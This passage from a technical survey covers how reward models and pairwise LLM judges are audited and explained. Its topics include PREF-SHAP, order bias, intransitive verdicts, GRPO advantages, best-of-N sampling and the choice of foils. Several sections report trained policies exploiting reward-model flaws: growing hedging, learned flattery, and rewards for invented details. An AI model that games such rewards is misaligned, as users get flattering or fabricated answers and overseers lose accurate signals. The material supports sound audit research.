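Suppose h is 2 when the target comes first and 0 when the foil comes first. Then the preference for the target is 1 and the advantage of coming first is also 1. An explanation of the first run alone would attribute the whole effect to the target's features, even though half of it is due to the target's position.

### Explaining a pair with PREF-SHAP

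Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, introduced PREF-SHAP to explain g directly. Its players are features that both items have, such as accuracy or length. In the notation used earlier for composites, the payoff of a set of features S is

v(S) = E[g(z(a, X, S), z(b, Y, S))],

where X and Y are independent draws from the reference distribution. A feature in S keeps its actual value in both items, and a feature outside S gets a random value in both. When S is empty, the formula compares two random items, and skew-symmetry makes the average zero. The Shapley values therefore add up to g(a, b).

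For A against B in the cycle above, with a marginal reference, accuracy gets +1, brevity −1 and warmth +1. If an auditor instead fitted one score per response to equal numbers of comparisons from the three pairs, all three scores would be equal by symmetry, leaving no margin to explain.

Joining the two items into one long input allows the use of an ordinary Shapley method, but it turns each feature into two players, one for each item, and squares the number of coalitions. It also lets the calculation remove a feature from one item while keeping it in the other. In the toy model, the target and foil A are both flattering. If half of the reference population is flattering, the joined method gives +1 to the target's flattery and −1 to foil A's. PREF-SHAP gives flattery 0 because it adds the feature to both responses at once and the effects cancel.

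The joined method can also give different explanations when the items swap places, because nothing in it links the two copies of a feature. In Hu and colleagues' synthetic data, the same feature received very different average values in the first and second positions, although the order was arbitrary. If both positions had the same reference population, exact values for a skew-symmetric g would only change sign after a swap, so the difference probably came from the reference data or the approximation. With a pairwise reward model, which is not skew-symmetric, even exact values would depend on the order.

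Hu and colleagues compared PREF-SHAP with the usual alternative: fitting one score (a utility) per item, explaining each item's utility, and subtracting one explanation from the other. The table shows how well the two kinds of model predicted the outcomes of new contests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Data | General preference function | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic contests | 0.98 | 0.71 |
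| Fights between chameleons | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pokémon battles | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Tennis matches | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Only the synthetic data have a known correct explanation. Each of 1,000 items belonged to one of three groups, and a different feature decided the winner for each pairing of groups. For contests between the first two groups, PREF-SHAP identified the deciding feature and showed that higher values win. Explaining the fitted utility showed neither of these things, because an item's utility is the same against every opponent. On the Pokémon data, PREF-SHAP found that both speed and type matter, while the utility explanation found only type.

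The evidence from the chameleons is weaker. PREF-SHAP suggested that longer jaws were a disadvantage, which an earlier analysis of the same 106 fights had not reported. The general model's better predictions don't confirm this explanation. None of the data involved text, and Hu and colleagues chose datasets that a single ranking fits badly. Their results are a warning for an auditor who fits scores to a pairwise judge's verdicts and then explains those scores.

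PREF-SHAP still needs a reference distribution. Hu and colleagues used a conditional one, but the method also works with the marginal reference that a reward audit needs. When g is a difference of scores, PREF-SHAP gives the same result as subtracting one Shapley explanation from another, and it depends on the reference in the same way.

### How training foils can reverse a margin

An ordinary reward model computes one score per response, even when no set of scores fits its training data. Xing gives an example in which this puts two responses in the wrong order. Responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but raters notice some differences more easily than others. Their log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. In every pair, most raters choose the better response, so there is no cycle. But the log odds around the triangle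 sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε rather than zero, so no set of scores fits them exactly.

For small ε, and with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, training the Bradley-Terry model amounts to a least-squares fit. If C's score is fixed at 0, the other two scores minimize

(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − ε)² + (r_B − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε, so r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. B scores higher than A, although raters preferred A to B and A is the better response. Solving the exact equations at ε = 0.4, where the approximation is rougher, gives the same order. In that case, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 47%.

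The reversal comes from C. B's lead over C is easy to see, which pulls B's score up, while A's lead over C is hard to see, which holds A's score down. Without C in the data, A would score ε higher than B. The mix of pairs matters too. If the comparison between A and B is w times as common as each of the others, the same calculation gives

r_A − r_B = (2w − 4)ε / (2w + 1),

so A outranks B only if w is greater than 2.

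In this example, the foils in the training data changed the sign of the margin as well as its explanation. An auditor could correctly explain which features led the model to score B above A and still be wrong to infer that raters favor those features. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of the raters' choices. A real reward model also learns from features shared by many responses, so a single unusual response would rarely have this much influence. A common type of foil could.

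### Pairwise and single-response judging

Language models can judge answers in pairs or one at a time, so researchers can test how seeing a second answer changes the judgment. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight judges do both. In pairwise mode, each judge saw the two answers in both orders and could declare a tie. In single mode, it scored each answer from 1 to 7.

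In the first test, each judge chose between two answers to an open-ended question. Another language model, told not to change the facts, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for single scores. In the second test, a program had checked that the original answers followed all the formatting instructions, and the judges were told to consider only whether answers followed those instructions. Single scores for an answer and its restyled version were equal 85% to 93% of the time, but pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

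These results are probably not due only to a seven-point scale being too coarse to register small differences. In a third test, when an assertive answer broke one or two instructions, single scores still ranked it below a compliant answer about as reliably as before, but pairwise accuracy fell sharply.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that pairwise judging did better on a different measure, how much judges agree about which systems are better. Anand estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliable one judge's ranking of systems would be with unlimited questions. When six current judges scored single answers from 0 to 5, the estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across four sets of questions. In a smaller pairwise experiment, in which four judges compared each system with the same baseline model in both orders, the estimate was 0.99.

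Single scoring was less affected by irrelevant style, while pairwise judging produced more consistent rankings across judges. Both findings can be true, because judges that share a bias toward assertive answers will agree with one another. The first finding matters more for an audit that looks for biases. Anand's pairwise experiment could not have revealed a cycle, because every comparison involved the same baseline, and a cycle requires comparing the other responses with each other too.

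The order of the answers had a large effect in these experiments. In Anand's experiments, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons Anand collected. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models, in which 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner when the order changed. Random noise alone can't explain a figure above 50%. If a judge picked a given answer with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

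Repeating a comparison can change the verdict too. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran 29 comparisons 50 times each, in random order, with two small OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The judges often picked a clear winner even though their average scores for the two answers were almost equal when each was scored separately. Newer judges can still have strong biases when comparing two answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), when two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek did so about half the time.

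### Cycles and changing partners

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested sets of three answers, showing the judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4% of prompts when the models that wrote the answers differed clearly in ability, and for 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had intransitive preferences for 21% to 23% of prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, but the ranking still changed with the baseline model. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores brought the ranking closer to human votes.

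Some apparent intransitivity comes from the way judges report ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found violations of transitivity in 15.2% of the sets of answers given to a Llama judge. Most involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. A judge that gave each answer a single score would produce the same pattern if it reported small differences as ties. Combining the judge's probabilities from both answer orders, instead of its final verdicts, reduced the violation rate to 4.4%.

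A ranking can also depend on the baseline even when preferences are transitive. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs. The strongest model, o3, made the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, and those prompts did not show how the others compared. The best baselines were mid-ranking models.

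### What an audit has to add

An auditor of a pairwise judge should run every comparison in both orders and explain the preference that remains after removing the order effect. If the winner depends entirely on the order, there is no stable preference between the responses to explain. A judge that samples its verdicts also needs repeated runs. Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability.

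The auditor also needs to vary the partner. If a judge has one score per response, then changing the target from a to a′ has the same effect on the log odds against every foil:

g(a′, b) − g(a, b) = r(a′) − r(a).

The auditor can remove the target's flattery, judge both versions against several foils and check whether the effect stays the same. The comparison should use log odds, because the same change in log odds moves a probability of 50% much more than one of 95%. If the effect varies across foils by more than repeated runs would explain, a finding such as "flattery adds two points" holds only for the foils tested. Adding up the log odds around triangles of responses also tests whether a response's score is independent of the foil, and it requires no rewriting.

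Attribution and patching need similar care. When the target comes second, the network processes it with the foil in context, so changing the foil can change a component's activity on the target even if the target's text stays the same.

An ordinary reward model passes both tests automatically. To detect a reversal like the one in Xing's example, the auditor has to check the preference data to see whether the sign of the margin matches the choices of raters who directly compared those two responses or similar ones.

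## The comparisons that policy training makes

The foils that matter for predicting a reward model's effect on a policy are the ones that training compares with each response. These comparisons may be quite different from the pairs in a benchmark or an audit. Training methods also differ in how much weight they give to the size of a margin.

### The best possible policy

When a penalty of strength β holds the policy near its starting point π₀, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

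π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β).

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the normalizing term Z(x) cancels. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by a factor that depends only on β and the margin between the two.

Suppose the toy model's eight responses start out equally likely and β is 1. The target scores two points higher than its plain version, so it becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The same factor applies to every pair that differs only in flattery, so the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 88%.

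The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. But developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, so what the policy learns also depends on the individual updates.

### Every update compares responses

In reinforcement learning, the average direction in which the policy's weights change is the policy gradient,

E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)],

where E is the average over the policy's responses and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. Developers usually subtract a baseline b(x) from the reward first, because this makes estimates from a few samples less noisy. It doesn't change the average, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*:

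E[b(x) ∇log π(y | x)] = b(x) Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The sum runs over all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

If any baseline will do, it may seem that training needs no foil. But the policy gradient is already an average over comparisons. For two independent samples y and y′ from the policy, multiplying out the brackets shows that it equals

½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) · (∇log π(y | x) − ∇log π(y′ | x))].

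For each pair of sampled responses to a prompt, training pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring one in proportion to the difference in their scores. The foils are therefore the policy's other responses to the same prompt, regardless of which baseline the developer subtracts from the reward.

### How GRPO scores a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the company DeepSeek, makes these comparisons explicit. It samples a group of G responses to a prompt, scores them and gives response i the advantage

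Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Lambert notes that developers often sample more responses per prompt for GRPO than for other algorithms, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that subtracting the group's mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the mean of the other responses. In a group of four, the numerator of the advantage is three quarters of the response's average margin over the other three.

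The denominator removes the scale of those margins, as two groups of four responses show.

| | Close group | Spread-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 5.0, 4.9, 4.9, 4.8 | 5, 2, 2, −1 |
| Mean | 4.9 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 2.12 |
| Top response's lead over the mean | 0.1 | 3 |
| Top response's advantage | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A margin of 0.1 means that about 52% of people would prefer the first response, compared with 95% for a margin of 3. GRPO gives the top response the same advantage in both groups. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the exact figure depends on how the software calculates the standard deviation. The other common convention gives 1.22 for both groups. Software also adds a small constant to the denominator, which matters only when the rewards are nearly identical.)

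The same thing happens in groups of other sizes. If seven of eight responses have equal rewards and the eighth scores slightly higher, its advantage is 2.47 however small the difference, according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the advantages depend only on the sign of the margin.

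A response's advantage can also change when its own score does not. If the last response in the close group scored −1 instead of 4.8, the top response's advantage would fall from 1.41 to 0.60, and the two middle responses would go from 0 to 0.56. One very bad foil therefore gives the other three responses nearly equal advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses this effect and shows that no advantage can exceed the square root of G − 1, however extreme the reward.

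An auditor of a reward model intended for GRPO should therefore examine close pairs as carefully as pairs with large margins. The effects of small differences will tend to cancel over many prompts if the differences are random, but if they consistently favor flattery, the policy will learn to flatter.

Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, and the two top responses then have advantages of 0.1 and 3. Liu and colleagues recommend this out of concern that the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert mentions the drawback that rare correct answers to hard questions then count for less.

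Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested removing the division by the standard deviation, using a reward model whose small score differences they expected to be noisy. The trained policy's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. They trained only one policy per method, so some of the gain may be due to chance. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program scored each answer 0 or 1. This fits their explanation that dividing by a small standard deviation mostly amplifies noise in the reward model's scores.

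Some of what a policy learns comes from the training algorithm rather than the reward. The original GRPO also divides each response's update by the response's length, so long wrong answers receive a weaker penalty per word than short ones. Liu and colleagues trained policies with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, regardless of length. Wrong answers were still much longer under the original GRPO than under a version without the two divisions. An auditor who sees a policy's answers getting longer should rule out this cause before blaming the reward model.

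### Best-of-N and stored pairs

In best-of-N sampling, each response competes with the other N − 1 samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the probability of selecting response y is

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ,

where F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. (They assume that no two responses have the same reward.) Only the order of the scores matters, so winning by 0.1 is as good as winning by 3.

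In the toy model, the target ranks second to the correct, short, flattering response, which scores 6. If all eight responses are equally likely, F is 7/8 and F⁻ is 6/8 for the target. Its chance of selection is 12.5% with one sample, 27% with four and 11% with sixteen. The chance is lower with sixteen samples than with four because sixteen samples include the 6-point response 88% of the time. As N grows, the foils that matter are increasingly the best responses the policy can produce. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), drawing one more sample mainly affects the outcome through responses near the top 1/N of scores, or about the top 6% when N is 16.

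Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) trains the policy on stored preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its foils are the rejected responses in the dataset, which stay the same as the policy changes.

### Different scores for equally good responses

Many prompts have several equally good answers, and once a policy is reliable, it will often produce a whole group of them. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives such answers different scores. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

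One proposal is to replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score. Both measures allow a tolerance. The better response must outscore the other by more than that amount, and scores that differ by less count as equal.

They tested four reward models on questions from the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) that have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The tolerance was about 10% of the spread of scores for the prompt. The table also shows results for a correction they call reward clustering.

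| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% | 97% | 42% | 53% |
| Skywork V2 | 98% | 96% | 45% | 50% |
| GRM | 97% | 83% | 41% | 79% |
| ArmoRM | 93% | 85% | 35% | 56% |

The raw models nearly always scored correct answers above wrong ones, but they gave different scores to more than half of the pairs that should have tied. The test may exaggerate this problem because it treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, when some are worse than others.

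Reward clustering scores each response several times while randomly switching off a few of the network's units, to roughly estimate how uncertain the score is. It then clusters responses whose scores are probably within a chosen distance of each other and replaces each score with its cluster's rank. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) explains that GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are identical. Raw reward models almost never produce exact ties, so GRPO keeps changing the policy even when all the responses are equally good. Clustering could give all four responses in the close group above the same rank, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

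To see whether a policy exploits such differences, Viswanathan and colleagues built preference data with a known flaw. In 80% of the pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 20%, both were equally correct, and the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the resulting rewards at first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. After 112 training steps it answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly" and went on in the same way. With clustered rewards, the policy settled on "I am a Casino" and kept its accuracy on the main task.

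They also trained policies with GRPO on the four public reward models, using three test sets and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they counted no significant losses. With only three runs per condition, however, this test could miss a serious failure. In one comparison, average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one clustered run began answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question. The difference wasn't significant because that run also made the results extremely variable. Some policies trained on raw rewards failed in the same way, so clustering may not be the cause.

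### Does accuracy on fixed pairs predict the trained policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed dataset that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy is not enough, because a reward model also has to separate the responses that the policy is likely to produce. They measure this by reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. It is half the average squared margin between two of those responses:

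Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²].

If the variance is low, the policy gradient is small and training is slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the proportion of pairs that came from the starting policy, and made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but with small margins. They then trained a policy on each one. Three of the six show the contrast.

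| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, small margins | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

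The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm, because there were very few reward models and one of them was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. High variance can also mislead. In a second experiment, training on the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not improve to match. The main experiment also used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so shrinking every margin by the same factor would make almost no difference under it.

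Other evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy better predicts policy performance when the test resembles the policy's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on policies trained with GRPO on 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and policy performance for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. But their accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. A score based on both the verdict and the reasoning predicted the policies' performance better.

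The choice of policy also matters. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models differed from one starting policy to another. Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy descend from different language models. Their benchmark's scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-N sampling but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. We would expect this difference if best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

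### Foils from the current policy

To predict the next training step, an auditor should sample groups of responses from the current policy and explain the margins within each group. For GRPO, they should also divide those margins by the group's standard deviation to see which differences will have the most influence. The prompts should come from the training set, because a reward model may separate the policy's responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

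These findings go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose a policy flatters the user in 1% of its responses. Only 8% of groups of eight then contain both flattering and plain responses, so most groups provide no evidence about flattery. But when one flattering response appears among seven plain ones that are otherwise equal, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.47. Once half of the responses are flattering, 99% of groups contain both kinds, and the effect is easy to detect. When 99% of responses are flattering, the share of mixed groups falls back to 8%. An auditor who sampled only the finished policy might conclude that flattery has little effect on reward, even though the reward for flattery is why nearly every response is flattering.

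Samples can also miss behavior that the policy has not yet found. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can't improve a policy that never samples a correct answer, because there is no reward to learn from. Similarly, a flaw in the reward model that no sampled response exploits has no effect on the next training step, but it may affect a later one. If β is 0.1, a two-point reward for flattery multiplies the odds of a flattering response by e²⁰, about 485 million, in the optimal policy. A policy that starts by flattering one user in a million would eventually flatter nearly all of them, if training ran long enough to find and reinforce those rare responses.

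A thousand samples from the starting policy would almost certainly contain no flattery, so an auditor would need a rewritten response to find the flaw in advance.

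## Choosing and reporting foils in an audit

Policy samples and rewritten responses are only two of the foils an auditor can use. The table compares six candidates.

| Foil | Question it answers | Main failure | Suitable audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response from a dataset | Why did the model rank this pair as it did? | It differs from the target in many ways at once | Checking whether the model agrees with raters, and for the same reasons |
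| Another sample from the policy | Which differences will training reinforce next? | It hides anything that all the samples share, and it goes out of date | Checking a reward model during policy training |
| Minimal rewrite of the target | Does the model reward this one feature? | The rewriter may change other things, and the policy may never write anything like the result | Testing for a suspected bias |
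| Empty or neutral response | How much does the content add? | Preference data may contain nothing like it, and a bland answer may score high | Finding the strongest and weakest parts of one response |
| Refusal | Why did answering beat declining? | Nearly everything in the answer is a difference | Checking whether the model rewards too many or too few refusals |
| The answer a reader expected | Why did this response win and not the one I had in mind? | Readers expect different answers, and the auditor has to guess | Explaining a surprising result to a particular person |

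Rejected responses are easy to obtain, and each comes with a human choice that the auditor can compare with the reward model's. But the two responses in a pair may come from different language models, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models favor the styles of particular language models. Part of the margin may then depend on which model wrote each response, a feature few auditors would list. The same problem arises if one model wrote the target response and another rewrites it.

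### Every possible one-word answer

If the contrast class is small enough, an auditor can score all of it with the reward model instead of sampling foils. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer. They tested ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scoring about 128,000 answers for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma.

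Two models from the same developer ranked answers quite differently. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first, and its lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

A token's rank is based on every alternative in the class, so choosing different foils within the class can't change it. But a statement such as "this word scores far above average" depends on what else is in the class, which here includes word pieces, code and blank spaces that no chatbot would offer as an answer. All ten models gave a few tokens much higher scores than the rest, which may reflect the vocabularies as much as the models' values.

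The finding about minority groups did hold with a second set of foils. Christian and colleagues took about 7,500 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website whose users had compared them in pairs 1.8 million times. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the website's users but 6,591st on average across the reward models. Junk foils can't explain that gap, but the website's users are not a representative sample, and the answers were still only a few words long. A model might score a phrase low on its own but treat it normally in a full sentence, so the result needs to be tested with longer answers.

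They also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Many words that scored high on one question scored low on the other, but "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both. These look like one-word versions of a neutral answer and a refusal, so an auditor who used them as foils might find that sensible answers lost. Common, bland words are also risky foils, because more frequent words tended to score higher. After allowing for how positive or negative each word is, this still held in two of the ten models for "best" and eight for "worst".

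Preference training does not fully support one of their comparisons. They searched one model for the highest-scoring short phrases and found that the top phrases for "worst" generally scored lower than those for "best" (4.6 compared with 8.3 for three-token phrases). Because those scores belong to different prompts, part of the difference may be an arbitrary offset.

An auditor also cannot assume that a ranking from one reward model applies to another. On the EloEverything items, the average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human votes. Two reward models produced more similar rankings when they came from the same base language model, even after allowing for their positions on a benchmark. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows this up with the same exhaustive search and controlled training runs.

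### Edited foils for suspected biases

Auditors can't score every possible paragraph, so they have to select foils for longer responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite then produced the foil without it, as in *RATE*, so both texts had been through the rewriter. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged each pair.

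The human verdicts were essential because the models' choices alone would make lists look like a worse bias than length. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did (around half the time), while the general-purpose models chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

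Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct all five biases by training on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not favored those features more than people did. To decide whether to correct a model's preference for lists over plain text, a developer needs to know how strongly people share it.

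Their data also show how much a finding can change with the foil. In 2,500 ordinary pairs from the reward models' training data, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it. In the edited pairs, people liked jargon less and lists more. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is easier to notice in isolation than in natural pairs, where it occurs with others. For example, an answer full of technical terms may also be the more expert one. The raters and questions also differed, so the foils may not be the whole explanation. Still, whether people prefer jargon seems to depend on whether the alternative is another writer's response or the same response in plain words.

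The edits were also strong. In one illustration, a sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The results show how the models respond when someone adds a lot of jargon. Two samples from a policy will usually differ much less, so the results don't show how often jargon determines which one a model prefers.

### Searching for biases nobody suspected

Bharadwaj and colleagues started from a list of five features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead had language models propose the features in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026). They sampled answers from six open models, scored them with the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, and had a language model name features more common in the high-scoring answers. Other models then edited each feature into sampled answers. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the average reward but a judge, Claude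 Sonnet 4.5, tended to prefer the version without it. In each round, the program kept the most promising features and proposed variations on them.

The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidates in seven of them. Ten passed a final test on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. One of the sampled answers had a typo, so the program tried typos, which lowered the reward, then repeated words, which lowered it further, and then extra spacing, which raised it. More worryingly, when users asked about events that never happened, adding specific invented details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

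The spacing result would probably hold against other foils, since the two texts contain the same words. The preference also appeared in many, but not all, of the other topics that call for conversational text. The model's preferences for ordinary formatting also depended on the prompts. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, it favored bold text but not lists, and on 64 requests for how-to guides, it favored both.

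Other results are less secure because of the responses that Wang and colleagues edited. In ten of the 15 randomly chosen pairs they print, the original answer is a refusal or a disclaimer about being unable to verify or judge something. One original is just "I can't fulfill that request," and the edited version adds a sentence about mistakes that get people caught sneaking into concerts. The foil is a bare refusal, so the reward model may simply prefer a refusal with something after it. An auditor could test this by adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the refusal, and by adding the concert sentence to a full answer.

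To save money, Wang and colleagues also used the unedited original as the foil instead of producing it with a second rewrite, so the margin includes any side effects of rewriting. To guard against this, they used three rewriting models from different companies and required the effect to appear with at least two of them. This helps unless the models make the same unintended changes.

Their paper includes a second definition of bias that uses no edits, which is the average reward of a policy's responses that have the feature minus the average for those that don't. They didn't use it because responses with a rare feature are hard to sample. It would also measure something different, as the toy reward model shows. Suppose a policy gives the target (correct, long, flattering) half the time and foil A (wrong, short, flattering) the other half. The long response scores 5 and the short one 2, so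 this definition gives a length bias of three points. But lengthening foil A adds two points and lengthening a short version of the target removes one, so the average effect of editing length is only 0.5 points. The three-point figure also includes the reward for being correct.

### The foil a reader assumes

An auditor may choose a foil carefully and then leave it out of the report. Readers can then assume a different foil and misunderstand the explanation. A similar misunderstanding arose when someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "because that's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

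Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied which foil people assume in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*. Participants read 15 short descriptions of everyday situations followed by questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" About 50 people chose what the questioner meant: why Sally and not Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Three other groups of about the same size saw the alternatives as events. One chose what could happen next, another what was closest to the actual event, and the third what could have happened instead.

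The third group's choices best predicted the assumed foil, accounting for 67% of the variation in how often people picked each foil, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for what could happen next. The experiment offered only three foils per question and concerned people's actions, so applying it to reward models is a guess. If the result carries over, readers who learn that a response "won because it was thorough" will compare it with whatever they think the model could have preferred instead. They may not think of a minimal rewrite, even though it is the closest alternative to the target.

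Language models don't reliably infer an unstated foil either. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 situations, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. For two small models, the choices matched in only five and six. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil explicitly when they ask a chatbot why-questions. The same advice applies to auditors who have a language model write or summarize their explanations.

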